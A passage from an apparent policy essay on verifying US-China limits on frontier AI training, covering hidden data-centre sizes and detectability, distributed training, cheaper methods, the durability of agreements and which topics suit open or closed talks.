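or about 29 days. On 10,000 hidden chips, it takes about 290 days. The table adds smaller sites, a run that needs a tenth as much computing, and what Koopmanschap and Barten say about finding a site of each size that nobody has tried to disguise.

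| Chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | A very large site that satellites can find |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 290 days | 29 days | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 8 years | 290 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
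| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A government that cheats therefore has to choose between speed and secrecy. With 100,000 chips, the training run would be over in less than a month, so an annual inspection could easily miss it, but the site would be hard to hide. With 10,000 chips, the other side would have more than nine months to notice, but the site would be close to the smallest size that satellites reliably find. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four of those.

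Concealment makes this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that, in an extreme case, a government could in principle hide 100,000 chips under the sea. Satellites would have the best chance of detecting the site during construction, if someone were watching the shipyards and cable-laying vessels. A mine would be more practical, because technicians could reach the machines and the digging would look like ordinary mining.

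A government could also divide the work among several sites. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would finish in 29 days if the connections between them caused no delay. Developers have shown that this can work on a smaller scale. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how participants, rewarded for contributing computing power, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links. Training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 1/200 of the run in the example.

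Rules that apply only to large sites invite this kind of evasion. As *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out, a developer could use many clusters that are each too small to report and not declare the model. The strictest proposal for an international agreement would limit unmonitored clusters to 16 chips. That would close most of this loophole, but it would also bring many universities and small companies under inspection.

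### Cheaper training and gains after training

A bigger problem is that better methods could let developers build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, which is the run of 10²⁵ operations in the table. A site with 1,000 chips could train that model in 290 days, and from outside it would look like a supermarket. Faster chips have the same effect. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same dangerous ability, until they were looking for buildings they could not tell apart from thousands of others.

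They would also find it hard to agree on a size threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a certain size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. On the 100,000 chips in the example, a run at the lowest limit would take seven hours and a run at the highest would take 290 days.

A government could obey the limit and still make its finished model more capable by training it further on a narrow task, giving it better tools, or letting it use more computing on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the computing used for answers can be spread over many sites, each too small to attract attention, and still add up to as much as one frontier site uses.

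Some proposals would therefore restrict the research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is about how governments could check compliance with such restrictions. This seems much harder than counting chips, because a few researchers may be enough to develop a new algorithm, and their work would not show up in satellite images.

Baker and colleagues accept that limits on computing will not stop violations indefinitely. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand a new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. Even a year's delay would be worthwhile, because it would leave enough time to repair a lot of hospital software.

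### Are the checks good enough for a deal?

Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic about verification, judge that countries could already verify some agreements, such as one to pool resources for a common project, and could share knowledge of AI risks if they accept that a rival may misuse it. They do not think anyone can yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but they expect this to become possible with five years of serious effort, even if training no longer needs large sites. Devices attached outside the chips might be ready within months, while new security features inside the chips would take years. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of weapons that carry their own AI, even after five years.

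Sceptics doubt both the technology and the motives. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm. Nobody has an equally reliable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious objection to rules about how a model behaves, but a weaker one to rules about how many chips a country uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a more general objection from a critic named Mueller, who says AI computing is "just distributed computing", which no government could realistically control. He may prove right if training spreads out, but for now frontier developers build enormous data centres, which are much easier to find.

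Better equipment is less likely to fix distrust. If Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap, as Jake Sullivan says, they could easily take an inspector for a spy. Studies of verification often set this problem aside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, assumes substantial political will. It also notes that the United States might not need an agreement if it kept its lead through chip controls and very strong security. The Trump administration's view is close to this.

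Even if checks work, a deal might not last long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so either could make faster progress if it secretly broke the agreement. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs, and in Gan's main example the deal stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, there would be no deal.

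Gan's figures are illustrative, and the model's cost of monitoring does not include the secrets a country loses by letting inspectors in. The real limit could therefore come sooner. But governments could delay it by restricting the production of new chips, which Baker and colleagues mention as a costly option.

Limited deals between the United States and China look feasible now. The two countries could agree on definitions, send incident notices, declare their largest data centres and run private tests on commercial models. If one of them cheated on any of these, the other would lose little. A cap on training is riskier, because a country that kept its word could fall behind one that did not, and neither could yet be confident of detecting the other's cheating. Five years from the study by Harack and colleagues is 2030, which is uncomfortably late if the AI Futures Project is right about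 2027. VOA reports that even Chris McGuire, who doubts that the relationship allows much more than the September agreement, thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

### What to discuss in the open

An open forum such as the Global Dialogue could work on definitions, reporting forms, test software and research into verification. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has already written a brief on how outsiders could confirm the way a frontier system was trained, what it can do and whether its developer tested it properly. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the nuclear inspectors' methods with what AI would need. Openness helps this research because a government is more likely to trust a verification device that its own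 engineers have tried to break. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people who find flaws in them.

The details of an incident, dangerous test questions, results from unreleased models and arrangements for visiting data centres belong in closed talks. Open and closed meetings could also divide a task. For example, an open forum could agree on what an incident report should contain, and the United States and China could then exchange completed reports in private. If the two countries ever built a neutral data centre, they would have to negotiate its security themselves, but they would need a host both could accept, and Switzerland would be an obvious candidate.

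Chip counting fits neither US-China talks nor the UN well. Washington and Beijing would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML is based; South Korea, where two of the three memory makers are based; and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, and China would almost certainly object to its joining any talks between governments.
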